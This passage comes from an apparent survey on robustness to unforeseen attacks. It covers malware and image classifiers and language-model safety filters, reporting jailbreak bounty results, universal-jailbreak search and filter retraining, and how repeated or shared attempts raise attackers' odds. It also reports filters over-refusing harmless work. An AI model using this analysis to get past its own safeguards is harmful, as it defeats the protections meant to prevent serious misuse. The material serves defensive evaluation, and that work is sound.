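Training on unrealistic attacks gave full protection to botnet detectors, some to text classifiers and practically none to Windows malware detectors. It was arguably the better choice for botnets, because training on realistic attacks did more harm to performance on unaltered traffic. For Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried feature-space attacks that obeyed the known rules of the file format, but these didn't help either. Producing four times as many unrealistic examples made no real difference for text or malware.

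Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the direction and size of the changes each attack makes. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the similarity for botnets was between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one port. For Windows malware, the similarity was only 0.39. The realistic attack also moved files about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless file, while the unrealistic attacks moved them only about 2% of that distance.

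Designers can therefore check a fast attack by producing a few realistic examples and seeing whether it changes features in the same way. But similar directions don't guarantee full protection. For text, the similarity was about 0.9, as high as for the Neris botnet, yet the protection was only partial. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the altered texts from the unrealistic attack were bunched together, while those from the realistic attack were much more spread out.

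The text results also depend on what counts as realistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider synonyms realistic because the text still reads naturally. A spelling checker removed 87% of the successful examples with replaced characters, compared with 7% of those with synonyms. But the people in Ke and colleagues' experiment often replaced characters and hardly ever used synonyms. A spam filter trained only on well-written attacks could therefore miss many of the changes people really make, unless it corrects spelling first.

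### Detectors that keep up with new malware

Malware detectors also face *drift*, changes over time that make old training data less useful. In *McNdroid* (2026), ordinary detectors trained on Android apps from 2013 did much worse on apps from 2016 and 2017 than on those from 2014, but their performance didn't always keep falling on later apps.

Some of this drift comes from attackers adapting to detectors. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools. But software also changes for other reasons. *TIF* (2025) points to new malware families with patterns absent from the training data, which can appear even if nobody is trying to fool a particular detector. Training on simulated evasion prepares a detector for altered versions of known malware, so there is no strong reason to expect it to help with a new family.

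Designers usually deal with drift through *active learning*, regularly having experts label some new files and retraining the detector on them. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, studied how active learning interacts with training against evasion. Their simulated attacker could add code from harmless apps to Android malware but not remove anything, so the malware kept working. The attacker could see only the detectors' verdicts, and it succeeded 78.8% of the time on average against seven detectors.

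Training on a stronger version of this attacker, which had full access to the detector, reduced its success rate to below 17%. It also protected against an older attack, whereas a detector trained on the older attack was more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection weakened when the attacker could use more kinds of code than the designer had simulated. The training also did little against drift. Retraining the protected detectors on newly labelled apps restored much of their accuracy but made them easier to evade again. McFadden and colleagues avoided this trade-off by combining training on simulated attacks with retraining on new apps.

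*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) examines a Windows detector that adapts to new malware every month. Over five monthly updates, a feature-space attack with full access to the unprotected detector always succeeded, while an attack that altered working programs succeeded 13% of the time. Training on feature-space attacks reduced their success rate to as low as 3.2% but gave no protection against altered programs. Training on altered versions of recent programs reduced the success rate of the program-altering attack to 5.1% and hardly affected the detection of unaltered malware, but the feature-space attack still always succeeded.

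An attacker could exploit that remaining weakness only with full access to the detector and a way to turn the altered features back into a working program, so it matters less than the lack of protection in the other direction. A designer who had tested the detector only with feature-space attacks would have thought it almost secure, even though training had done nothing to stop the attacks that could be carried out in practice.

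In both studies, the researchers altered the malware themselves, so the results don't show how real malware authors would respond to the protected detectors. Accuracy on later samples alone can't show this either. McFadden and colleagues note that drift and evasion are partly intertwined, since malware authors improve their programs and avoid detection at the same time. One way to separate the two would be to deploy two similar detectors, let the public test files against only one of them, and compare their accuracy on the same new malware. Ordinary drift would affect both, so a larger drop in the public detector's accuracy would suggest that attackers were adapting to it.

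## Does training against one kind of image attack protect against others?

Training an image classifier against one kind of attack usually gives partial protection against others, but little of that protection remains if the attacker can pick whichever kind works best on each image. Malware detectors have the same weakness, and some that withstood the attack they were trained on caught nothing when researchers tried a different one. The problem is easier to study in images because researchers don't have to check that an altered file still runs.

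### Threat models

A *threat model* specifies which changes an attacker can make. For each image x, it gives a set N(x) of altered versions, which includes x itself. Adversarial training looks for the classifier h that minimises

the average over images of [the maximum of ℓ(h(x′), y) over all x′ in N(x)],

where y is the correct category and ℓ is the loss.

Most of the research uses two threat models. The *L∞* threat model limits the change to each colour value, often to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The *L2* model limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. A common limit is 0.5 when colour values range from 0 to 1.

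An L∞ limit of 8/255 on each colour value and an L2 limit of 0.5 on the whole image each allow changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255 is allowed under L∞ but gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, well over the L2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 is allowed under L2 but is about 16 times the L∞ limit. Other attacks, such as bending the image slightly, shifting its colours or adding artificial snow, fit neither description.

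### Trained on one attack, tested on others

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on photographs from 100 categories and tested them against eight attacks. Their score is a network's accuracy against an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy they could get by training on that attack. The last column shows the average score for six attacks other than L∞ and L2.

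| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | L∞ score | Average score, six other attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, up to 4 steps | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, up to 16 steps | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, up to 32 steps | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Increasing the L∞ limit from 4 steps to 16 made the networks better against L∞ attacks but worse against the others, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 9 points. A designer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have seen only the improvement. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice as much computing as L2 alone and added almost no protection. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also reports that training against one attack can leave a network more vulnerable to another.

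Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) extended the benchmark to new attacks and larger networks. A standard network's average accuracy over eight unforeseen attacks was 1.6% after ordinary training, 10.0% after L∞ training and 13.9% after L2 training. Both kinds of adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at least 20 percentage points. DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge collection of images without adversarial training, averaged 27.7% against the same attacks and classified 86.1% of unaltered images correctly. DINOv2's size and training data make the comparison uneven, but adversarial training is clearly not the only source of protection.

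In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (February 2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 against 12 attacks. The table gives the networks' accuracy, in per cent, against some of these attacks.

| Attack | Trained on L2 | Trained on L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.1 | 85.5 |
| L2 | 70.0 | 59.4 |
| L∞ | 29.4 | 51.0 |
| Warping | 0.8 | 6.3 |
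| Recolouring | 33.7 | 56.3 |
| Snow | 24.6 | 36.8 |
| JPEG (changes to the compressed image) | 64.2 | 54.0 |
| Glitch (shifted colour bars) | 80.3 | 75.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 44.3 | 48.7 |
| Worst of all 12 for each image | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Of the last two rows, the average is relevant if the kind of attack does not depend on the image or the network, and the other if an attacker can try all 12 kinds on each image. Such an attacker defeats both networks almost every time. The high figures are hard to interpret without an undefended network for comparison, because an attack such as glitch may be weak at the strength tested.

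### When two attacks make opposite demands

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for some pairs of attacks, no classifier can withstand both. In a version of their example, the category is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the category 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 times the category, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 300 or −300, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the category 99.9% of the time.

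An L∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the sum of the weak features by 600, enough to make it point to the wrong category, but can't flip the sign of the strong feature. An L1 attacker, whose changes across all features can total at most 2, can flip the strong feature but can shift the sum of the weak ones by only 2. Each attack therefore defeats the features that withstand the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, the error rate of a classifier that ignores the image.

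The conflict was milder on real photographs. A network trained only on L∞ attacks was right 71.0% of the time against L∞ attacks, and one trained only on L1 attacks was right 66.2% of the time against L1 attacks. A network trained on whichever attack was worse for each image withstood both on 61.1% of images, about 5 points below the maximum these figures would allow. The network trained only on L∞ attacks withstood both on 16.4%.

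However, training against two attacks doesn't protect as well against combinations of them. A network trained on both L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker could use either one. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a weaker version of each.

Training can fail even within a single threat model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined a network trained on images altered by a fast attack that follows the gradient for one step. The network misclassified 26.6% of images that this attack had altered to fool it, but 36.3% of images altered, within the same limit on changes, to fool a different, undefended network. It had learned to make its gradient misleading, which weakened the attack simulated in training more than it improved the network's resistance to attack. To address this,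 Tramèr and colleagues added images altered to fool other, fixed networks to the training data.

### Discrepancy between attacks

Tramèr and colleagues also bound the error that such a network will make on a new attack. They treat each training attack Aᵢ, and the new attack A*, as a fixed distribution of altered images. The *discrepancy* between an Aᵢ and A* is the largest value, over all pairs of classifiers h₁ and h₂ in the set, of

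|P(h₁ and h₂ agree on an image from Aᵢ) − P(h₁ and h₂ agree on an image from A*)|.

With high probability, the gap between a classifier's training error and its error on the new attack is at most the average discrepancy over the training attacks, plus terms that shrink as the sample grows. Discrepancy is never larger than the total-variation distance used in the earlier bounds for people's responses, because it is calculated over only one type of event.

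Tramèr and colleagues explain that discrepancy is small when the attacks rank classifiers by robustness in much the same way, but the formula requires more than this. Suppose one classifier in the set labels every altered image correctly. Any other classifier's agreement with it then equals that other classifier's accuracy, so a small discrepancy means that each classifier is about as accurate against one attack as against the other. For example, a new attack that doubles every network's error leaves the ranking unchanged, but if one network's error rises from 20% to 40%, the discrepancy is at least 0.2.

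The bound is informative when the new attack closely resembles the old ones or the classifiers are simple. Large neural networks can probably recognise the traces that an attack leaves, so two of them could agree on every image from the training attacks and disagree on every image from the new one. The discrepancy would then be 1, and the bound wouldn't limit the error. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who studies the finished network, because A* would then depend on the network.

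### Variation within the threat model

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, do allow the attacker to adapt to the network. They consider a training threat model S and a larger one, T, which the real attacker uses. Let φ(x) be the features that the network computes from an image, such as its scores for the different categories. The *variation* V(φ, N) is the average over images of the largest distance between φ(x₁) and φ(x₂) for any two altered versions x₁ and x₂ in N(x). If an attacker can barely move the features, he can barely change the loss, so

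loss under T − loss under S ≤ C · V(φ, T),

where C depends on how sharply the loss can change with the features.

The designer can't measure V(φ, T) without knowing T, but can bound it if there is an *expansion function* s such that V(φ, T) ≤ s(V(φ, S)) for every network in the set. The function must increase with variation and approach zero as variation does. With such a function, the extra loss is at most C · s(V(φ, S)), and the designer can lower this limit by reducing variation on the training attacks.

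For a single feature that is a weighted sum of colour values, the expansion function can be a straight line. With the CIFAR-10 limits above, the feature varies at most 16 times as much under L2 attacks as under L∞ attacks, and at most 3.5 times as much under L∞ as under L2. The guarantee is therefore tighter for a designer who trains against L2 attacks than for one who trains against L∞ attacks.

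In ordinary training, S contains only the unaltered image, so the variation over S is always zero, whatever an attacker could do. In general, then, no expansion function exists for ordinary training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal leave open whether one exists for neural networks. They measured variation in 315 saved copies of 15 networks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope worked as an expansion function for all of them, but they tested only L∞ and L2 attacks. They warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly. A low limit on the *extra* loss also doesn't guarantee a useful network, since one that gives every image the same scores has no variation.

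To apply the theory, the researchers added a penalty on variation to adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all of the attacks tested, which were the training attack, stronger L∞ and L2 attacks, warping and recolouring.

| Dataset and training attack | Penalty | Unaltered images | Training attack | All attacks |
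| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.3 |
| | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 12.6 |
| ImageNette, L∞ | No | 80.6 | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| | Yes | 78.0 | 50.8 | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | No | 60.9 | 36.0 | 0.4 |
| | Yes | 51.5 | 38.3 | 3.1 |

The penalty helped in every case, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by anywhere from under 3 points to about 10. On CIFAR-10, even the improved networks failed against at least one attack on more than 87% of images.

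These gains fit the theory but don't show that variation is the cause. In the 2025 tests with 12 attacks, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty on how much random noise changes a network's scores. With L2 training, this penalty raised the share of images that withstood every attack from 0.1% to 6.2%, while the variation penalty raised it to 5.4%. Making the network less sensitive in general may matter more than the exact quantity in the bound.

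### Training on everything people can't see

A designer could train against every change that a viewer wouldn't notice, instead of choosing a mathematical limit. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) approximate this set of changes with a distance based on how differently two images activate the units inside a neural network. They checked the distance by showing people about 2,800 pairs of images. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of viewers who thought the images were different.

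The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10, again in per cent, after *perceptual training* and after training on narrower attacks. One perceptual version measures distance with the network being trained, and the other uses a separate network.

| Trained on | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
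| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Warping | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst of the four for each image | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual, same network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| Perceptual, separate network | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

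Perceptual training did at least as well against all four attacks as training on those four, and took a quarter of the time. One version lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 12 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and the other by 23. Both versions did much worse against L∞ attacks than a network trained on L∞ alone, so training on a single kind of attack is still better when a designer is sure that is the kind the classifier will face.

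The training also gave little protection against the strongest perceptual attack, which reduced the last network's accuracy to 9.8% using only half the distance allowed in training. The faster attack used during training evidently missed many harmful changes. When Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal added their variation penalty, accuracy against the strong attack rose to 30.8%, with no loss on unaltered images. The threat model still excludes visible changes, such as a bright sticker on a road sign.

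### Similarity or coverage?

Protection between two attacks can be much stronger in one direction than the other, so it can't depend only on how similar the attacks are. In the table, training on L∞ raised accuracy against recolouring from 0.4% to 54.5%, not far below the 65.0% from training on recolouring itself. Training on recolouring raised accuracy against L∞ only to 8.5%, compared with 49.0% from L∞ training. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on larger photographs, L2 training also helped a lot against the JPEG attack, but JPEG training barely helped against L2.

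A better explanation is that training against one attack protects against another when it covers the kinds of changes the other makes. Recolouring makes modest changes to individual colour values, much like those in L∞ training. But most L∞ changes aren't recolourings, because they can alter two pixels of the same colour in different ways. The effect of perceptual training also fits this explanation. Nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 or warping attacks were also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, whereas the images vulnerable to L2 attacks overlapped only partly with those vulnerable to warping.

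An attack's family is a poor guide to whether a network will resist it. The 12 attacks in the 2025 tests included an "elastic" attack, which Kaufmann and colleagues had adapted from the warping attack by smoothing the distortions. The L2-trained network classified 45.1% of images correctly under the elastic attack and 0.8% under the original. The difference may come from the attack strengths chosen as well as the smoothing, so a designer has to test protection at several strengths rather than infer it from a description of the attack.

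### Updating a defence as attacks arrive

A designer who can't cover every attack in advance can retrain the classifier when a new one appears. *NAPPure* (2025), which instead tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification, describes such retraining as unavoidable for adversarial training. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues studied how to retrain with little computation. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 attacks, then introduced warping, L∞ and recolouring attacks one at a time, with a short round of further training after each.

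Training only on the newest attack made the network less accurate against earlier ones. After the round on warping, its accuracy against L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. After the round on L∞, its accuracy against warping fell from 54.5% to 11.2%. Mixing old attacks into each round prevented most of these losses, and a penalty on how far attacks move the network's scores helped further. The table shows the results after all four attacks.

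| Method | Unaltered images (%) | All four attacks (%) | Total training time (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updates on the newest attack only | 90.4 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| Updates on old and new attacks | 86.6 | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Same, with the penalty throughout | 87.6 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch of images | 86.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 84.3 | 37.4 | 61.1 |

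Updating doesn't clearly save time overall, since training from scratch on randomly chosen attacks took the least time and protected slightly better than updating without the penalty. That method may be unreliable, though. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, which used a different network and a larger L2 limit, it withstood all four attacks on only 0.7% of images. Updating has a clearer advantage once the network is in use, because each round with the penalty took about three hours, and attackers could exploit the network's weakness until the round finished. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch gave better protection than updating.

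The penalty also helped against an attack the network had not trained on. A network trained only on L2 attacks with the penalty correctly classified 48.2% of warped images, compared with 2.1% without it, and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

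## Do language-model safety filters stop attacks they were not trained on?

Safety filters for language models stop most attacks of kinds missing from their training data, but skilled people who keep trying have usually found some that get through. A *safety filter* is a classifier that checks requests and the model's answers, and blocks those that could help someone do serious harm, such as make a chemical weapon. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting an answer despite these protections. Developers worry most about *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that work for almost every harmful request in a field, because a non-expert would need many answers to carry out a complicated project.

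### From a written policy to a filter

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trains its filters mainly on invented examples of misuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method:

1. Write a policy, which they call a constitution. It lists content to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and related content to allow, such as school chemistry.
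2. Have a language model that lacks the usual safety training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Vary these examples automatically by paraphrasing them, translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones.
4. Add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests, then train one classifier on requests and another on answers.

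The response model here is the generator of synthetic attacks in steps 2 and 3. Unlike the response models for loan applicants, it has no manipulation cost, although real attackers face one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions directly and through two jailbreaks. It answered 74% correctly when asked directly, but 32% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past a filter may therefore end up with a poor answer.

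### Synthetic attacks and paid testers

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) looking for a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reported attempts worked on all ten questions, and only nine worked on more than six.

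However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. That much over-defence would be unacceptable in a product, and it may partly explain why the prototype withstood the testers, since a filter can block more attacks by refusing more of everything.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical filter for chemical weapons and tested it on synthetic attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques left out of the automatic variations in training. The filter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%.

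The increase in refusals was about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations and was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for chemistry questions. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader policy, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. They chose the filter's two thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own test collection. This probably didn't inflate the result much, because they had only two numbers to adjust.

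So the two main results come from different filters. People tested one that was too strict to use, while the practical one was tested with synthetic attacks.

### A week of public testing

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filter against chemical-weapons content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, covers 339 people who got an answer to at least one of the eight questions. Together they spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

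The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained the filter and investigated people who kept triggering it.

With no filter, people's attacks succeeded less often per attempt than the synthetic ones. Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of prompts from the paid test and found that 14% succeeded without a filter, compared with 86% of the synthetic attacks. With the prototype's filter, 0.5% of the sampled prompts succeeded. The synthetic attacks did better per attempt because the researchers had discarded those that didn't work on an unprotected model, while the human sample included failed attempts. But people can learn from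 a failure and change their approach, and they need only one method that works.

Defences that score well against fixed sets of attacks have often done far worse against attackers who adapt to them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that people publicly broke even leading defences within hours of release.

### The next version

After further testing exposed weaknesses in the earlier design, Cunningham and colleagues made two main changes. One classifier now reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To save computing, a lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

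In the newest version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model computes anyway while it writes. The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges, so the harmless opening of a harmful answer is labelled harmful. If half of all exchanges with a certain opening are harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for that opening.

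Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each position t by

exp(z_t) / Σₛ exp(z_s),

where z_t is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens (words or parts of words). Positions with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat an opening as harmless until something harmful follows. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, because a single alarm is enough to cut off the answer.

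The table compares the versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal one got such answers to all eight.

| Filter | Testers' attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal ones | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
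| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

These counts are too small to show how much safer the newest version is. If it were no better than the earlier one, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time and no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. These figures assume equally skilled testers and a constant chance of success per attempt. Universal jailbreaks may also exist for versions with a zero in the table. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version without the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

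The reduction in computation is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newest version adds roughly 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the original. Refusals fell by about a third in the like-for-like comparison in the table. The paper also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures come from different measurements.

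### Retraining on a few observed attacks

If some attacks will always succeed, a developer can try to learn from them quickly. Peng and colleagues tested this with six jailbreak strategies and three language models. They started with one successful example of each strategy, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, and retrained a filter on the imitations and harmless requests.

The success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% for attacks that used modified versions of them. On average over both kinds of test, 1.3% of attacks succeeded when the filter trained on the full set of imitations, compared with about 12% when it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests.

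Peng and colleagues call the modified versions "out-of-distribution", but each is a variant of a strategy the filter had already seen. They didn't test entirely new strategies, so the results show only that a filter can generalise from one example of a strategy to its variants, which is easier than stopping a new kind of attack. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards. As they point out, rapid retraining is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to misuse where a single answer can do great harm.

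Anthropic had to retrain a filter in this way in June 2026. Three days after the company released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted exports of the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity filter, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the retrained filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter blocks techniques it doesn't target. Anthropic adds that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do.

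### Blocking more than necessary

Anthropic can tolerate some missed attacks because it deliberately makes the filter block more than it needs to. Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5 divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The filter is meant to block the two more dangerous categories, but it also blocks a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. A jailbreak that only just gets past the filter will therefore usually unlock one of these low-risk or benign requests rather than anything dangerous.

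Safety filters also block harmless requests, a problem called over-defence. The filters on Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass blocked requests to a weaker model. At launch, this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic initially blocked almost everything in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the policy to allow more harmless uses, generated new training data from it and retrained the filter. This cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, but the filter still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

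The filters did well in testing before the release. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that testers in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only for specific, simpler tasks. Cunningham and colleagues' newest filter had been tested with about twice as many attempts.

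### Tests by outsiders

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. It found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at less than $300 each. The comparison covers all of a model's protections, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to filters.

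The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, based on an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, describes the attacks as about 1,500 combinations of publicly known jailbreaks and a few new ones. Gleave emphasised that the test was deliberately easier than the hardest possible one, which would use attacks that adapt to each refusal.

Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) look for new jailbreaks and measure how long it takes them. As of December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but finding them was getting harder for some models and subjects. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, puts the times at 10 minutes and 7 hours.

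Davies attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. Across the models AISI tested, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Protection also depended on the subject. In one comparison, it took five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes to get other harmful content. A policy that concentrates on the most dangerous subjects can therefore leave a model with very little protection on others.

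### What a low success rate means

If a filter stops 95% of synthetic attacks built with unfamiliar techniques, it has learned more than the exact examples in its training data. It will probably stop most people who copy a known jailbreak without changing it, which is useful because many would-be attackers may do no more than that. As with image classifiers, though, the average block rate doesn't show how well the filter works against an attacker who chooses the most effective attack.

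Suppose a test set has equal numbers of 23 kinds of attack. One filter misses one in 23 attacks of every kind, while another blocks 22 kinds completely and always misses the last. Both let through 4.3% of attacks, but anyone who tries all 23 kinds against the second filter will find a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues partly checked for this and found that no technique in their test got answers to all ten questions, but the check doesn't cover techniques outside the test.

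An attacker can get an answer to a single question past the first filter by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 4.4% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51% after 16 attempts and 99% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that blocks a prompt will usually block a near copy too, but an attacker who learns from refusals can do better than these figures.

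The number of attackers matters because they can share what they find. Testers of Cunningham and colleagues' newest filter found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, the 300,000 chats in the public demo would have revealed one or two. A filter that makes jailbreaks four times as hard to find gives no extra protection if four times as many equally skilled people are looking, unless the developer notices failed attempts and either stops the attackers or retrains the filter before one succeeds.

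## What can a designer do when the response is uncertain?

A designer can retrain the classifier after people behave in ways nobody predicted, or choose in advance a classifier that does tolerably well under every response the designer considers possible. The second approach limits the worst error but usually reduces accuracy somewhat if the original prediction was right.

Suppose the designer in the score example knows only that people can add between 1 and 3 points. The table gives the error for three bars.

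| Bar | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

With the bar at 7, the error is at most 10%, while at 6 or 8 it can reach 20%. A designer who guessed b = 1 and moves the bar from 6 to 7 as a precaution loses 10 percentage points of accuracy if the guess was right and gains 10 if b is 3. A designer who guessed b = 2 loses no accuracy, because 7 was already the best bar for that guess.

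The safest bar isn't always in the middle of the range. If three quarters of applicants are unqualified and spread evenly below 5, and the rest are qualified and spread evenly above it, the safest bar is 7.5. The error is then at most 7.5%, compared with up to 15% for a bar at 7.

The 10% limit also holds only if everyone has the same b. If b can vary from person to person between 1 and 3, then in the worst case every unqualified applicant can add 3 points and every qualified one only 1. With evenly spread scores, the error is then 20% for any bar between 6 and 8.

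### The worst cost in a set

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, who proved that a small error in the assumed cost can be ruinous, propose a remedy for designers with only one attempt. The designer gives a lower and an upper limit for the cost of changing each feature. All cost functions within these limits form the uncertainty set C, and training looks for the weights β that solve

min over β of [the maximum of R_c(β) over all costs c in C],

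where R_c(β) is the average of the strategic hinge loss from earlier, max{0, 1 − y(β·x + k)}, if c is the true cost. Here k = u‖β‖* is the most that anyone can add to her score, and the dual norm ‖β‖* is large when the classifier relies on features that are cheap to change. The costs affect the loss only through k. To find the worst cost for given weights, the algorithm therefore has to search over only one number:

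1. Compute the smallest and largest k that the uncertainty set allows.
2. For each training case, find the k at which its loss reaches zero or starts to rise from zero.
3. Sort these values and compute the average loss at each one within the range, and at both ends.
4. Return a cost function that produces the k with the highest average loss.

The search could be even shorter, because the designer only needs to compare the lowest costs in the set with the highest. Each case's loss is a convex function of k, so the average loss is too, and a convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends. Likewise, the worst case in the score example is always b = 1 or b = 3.

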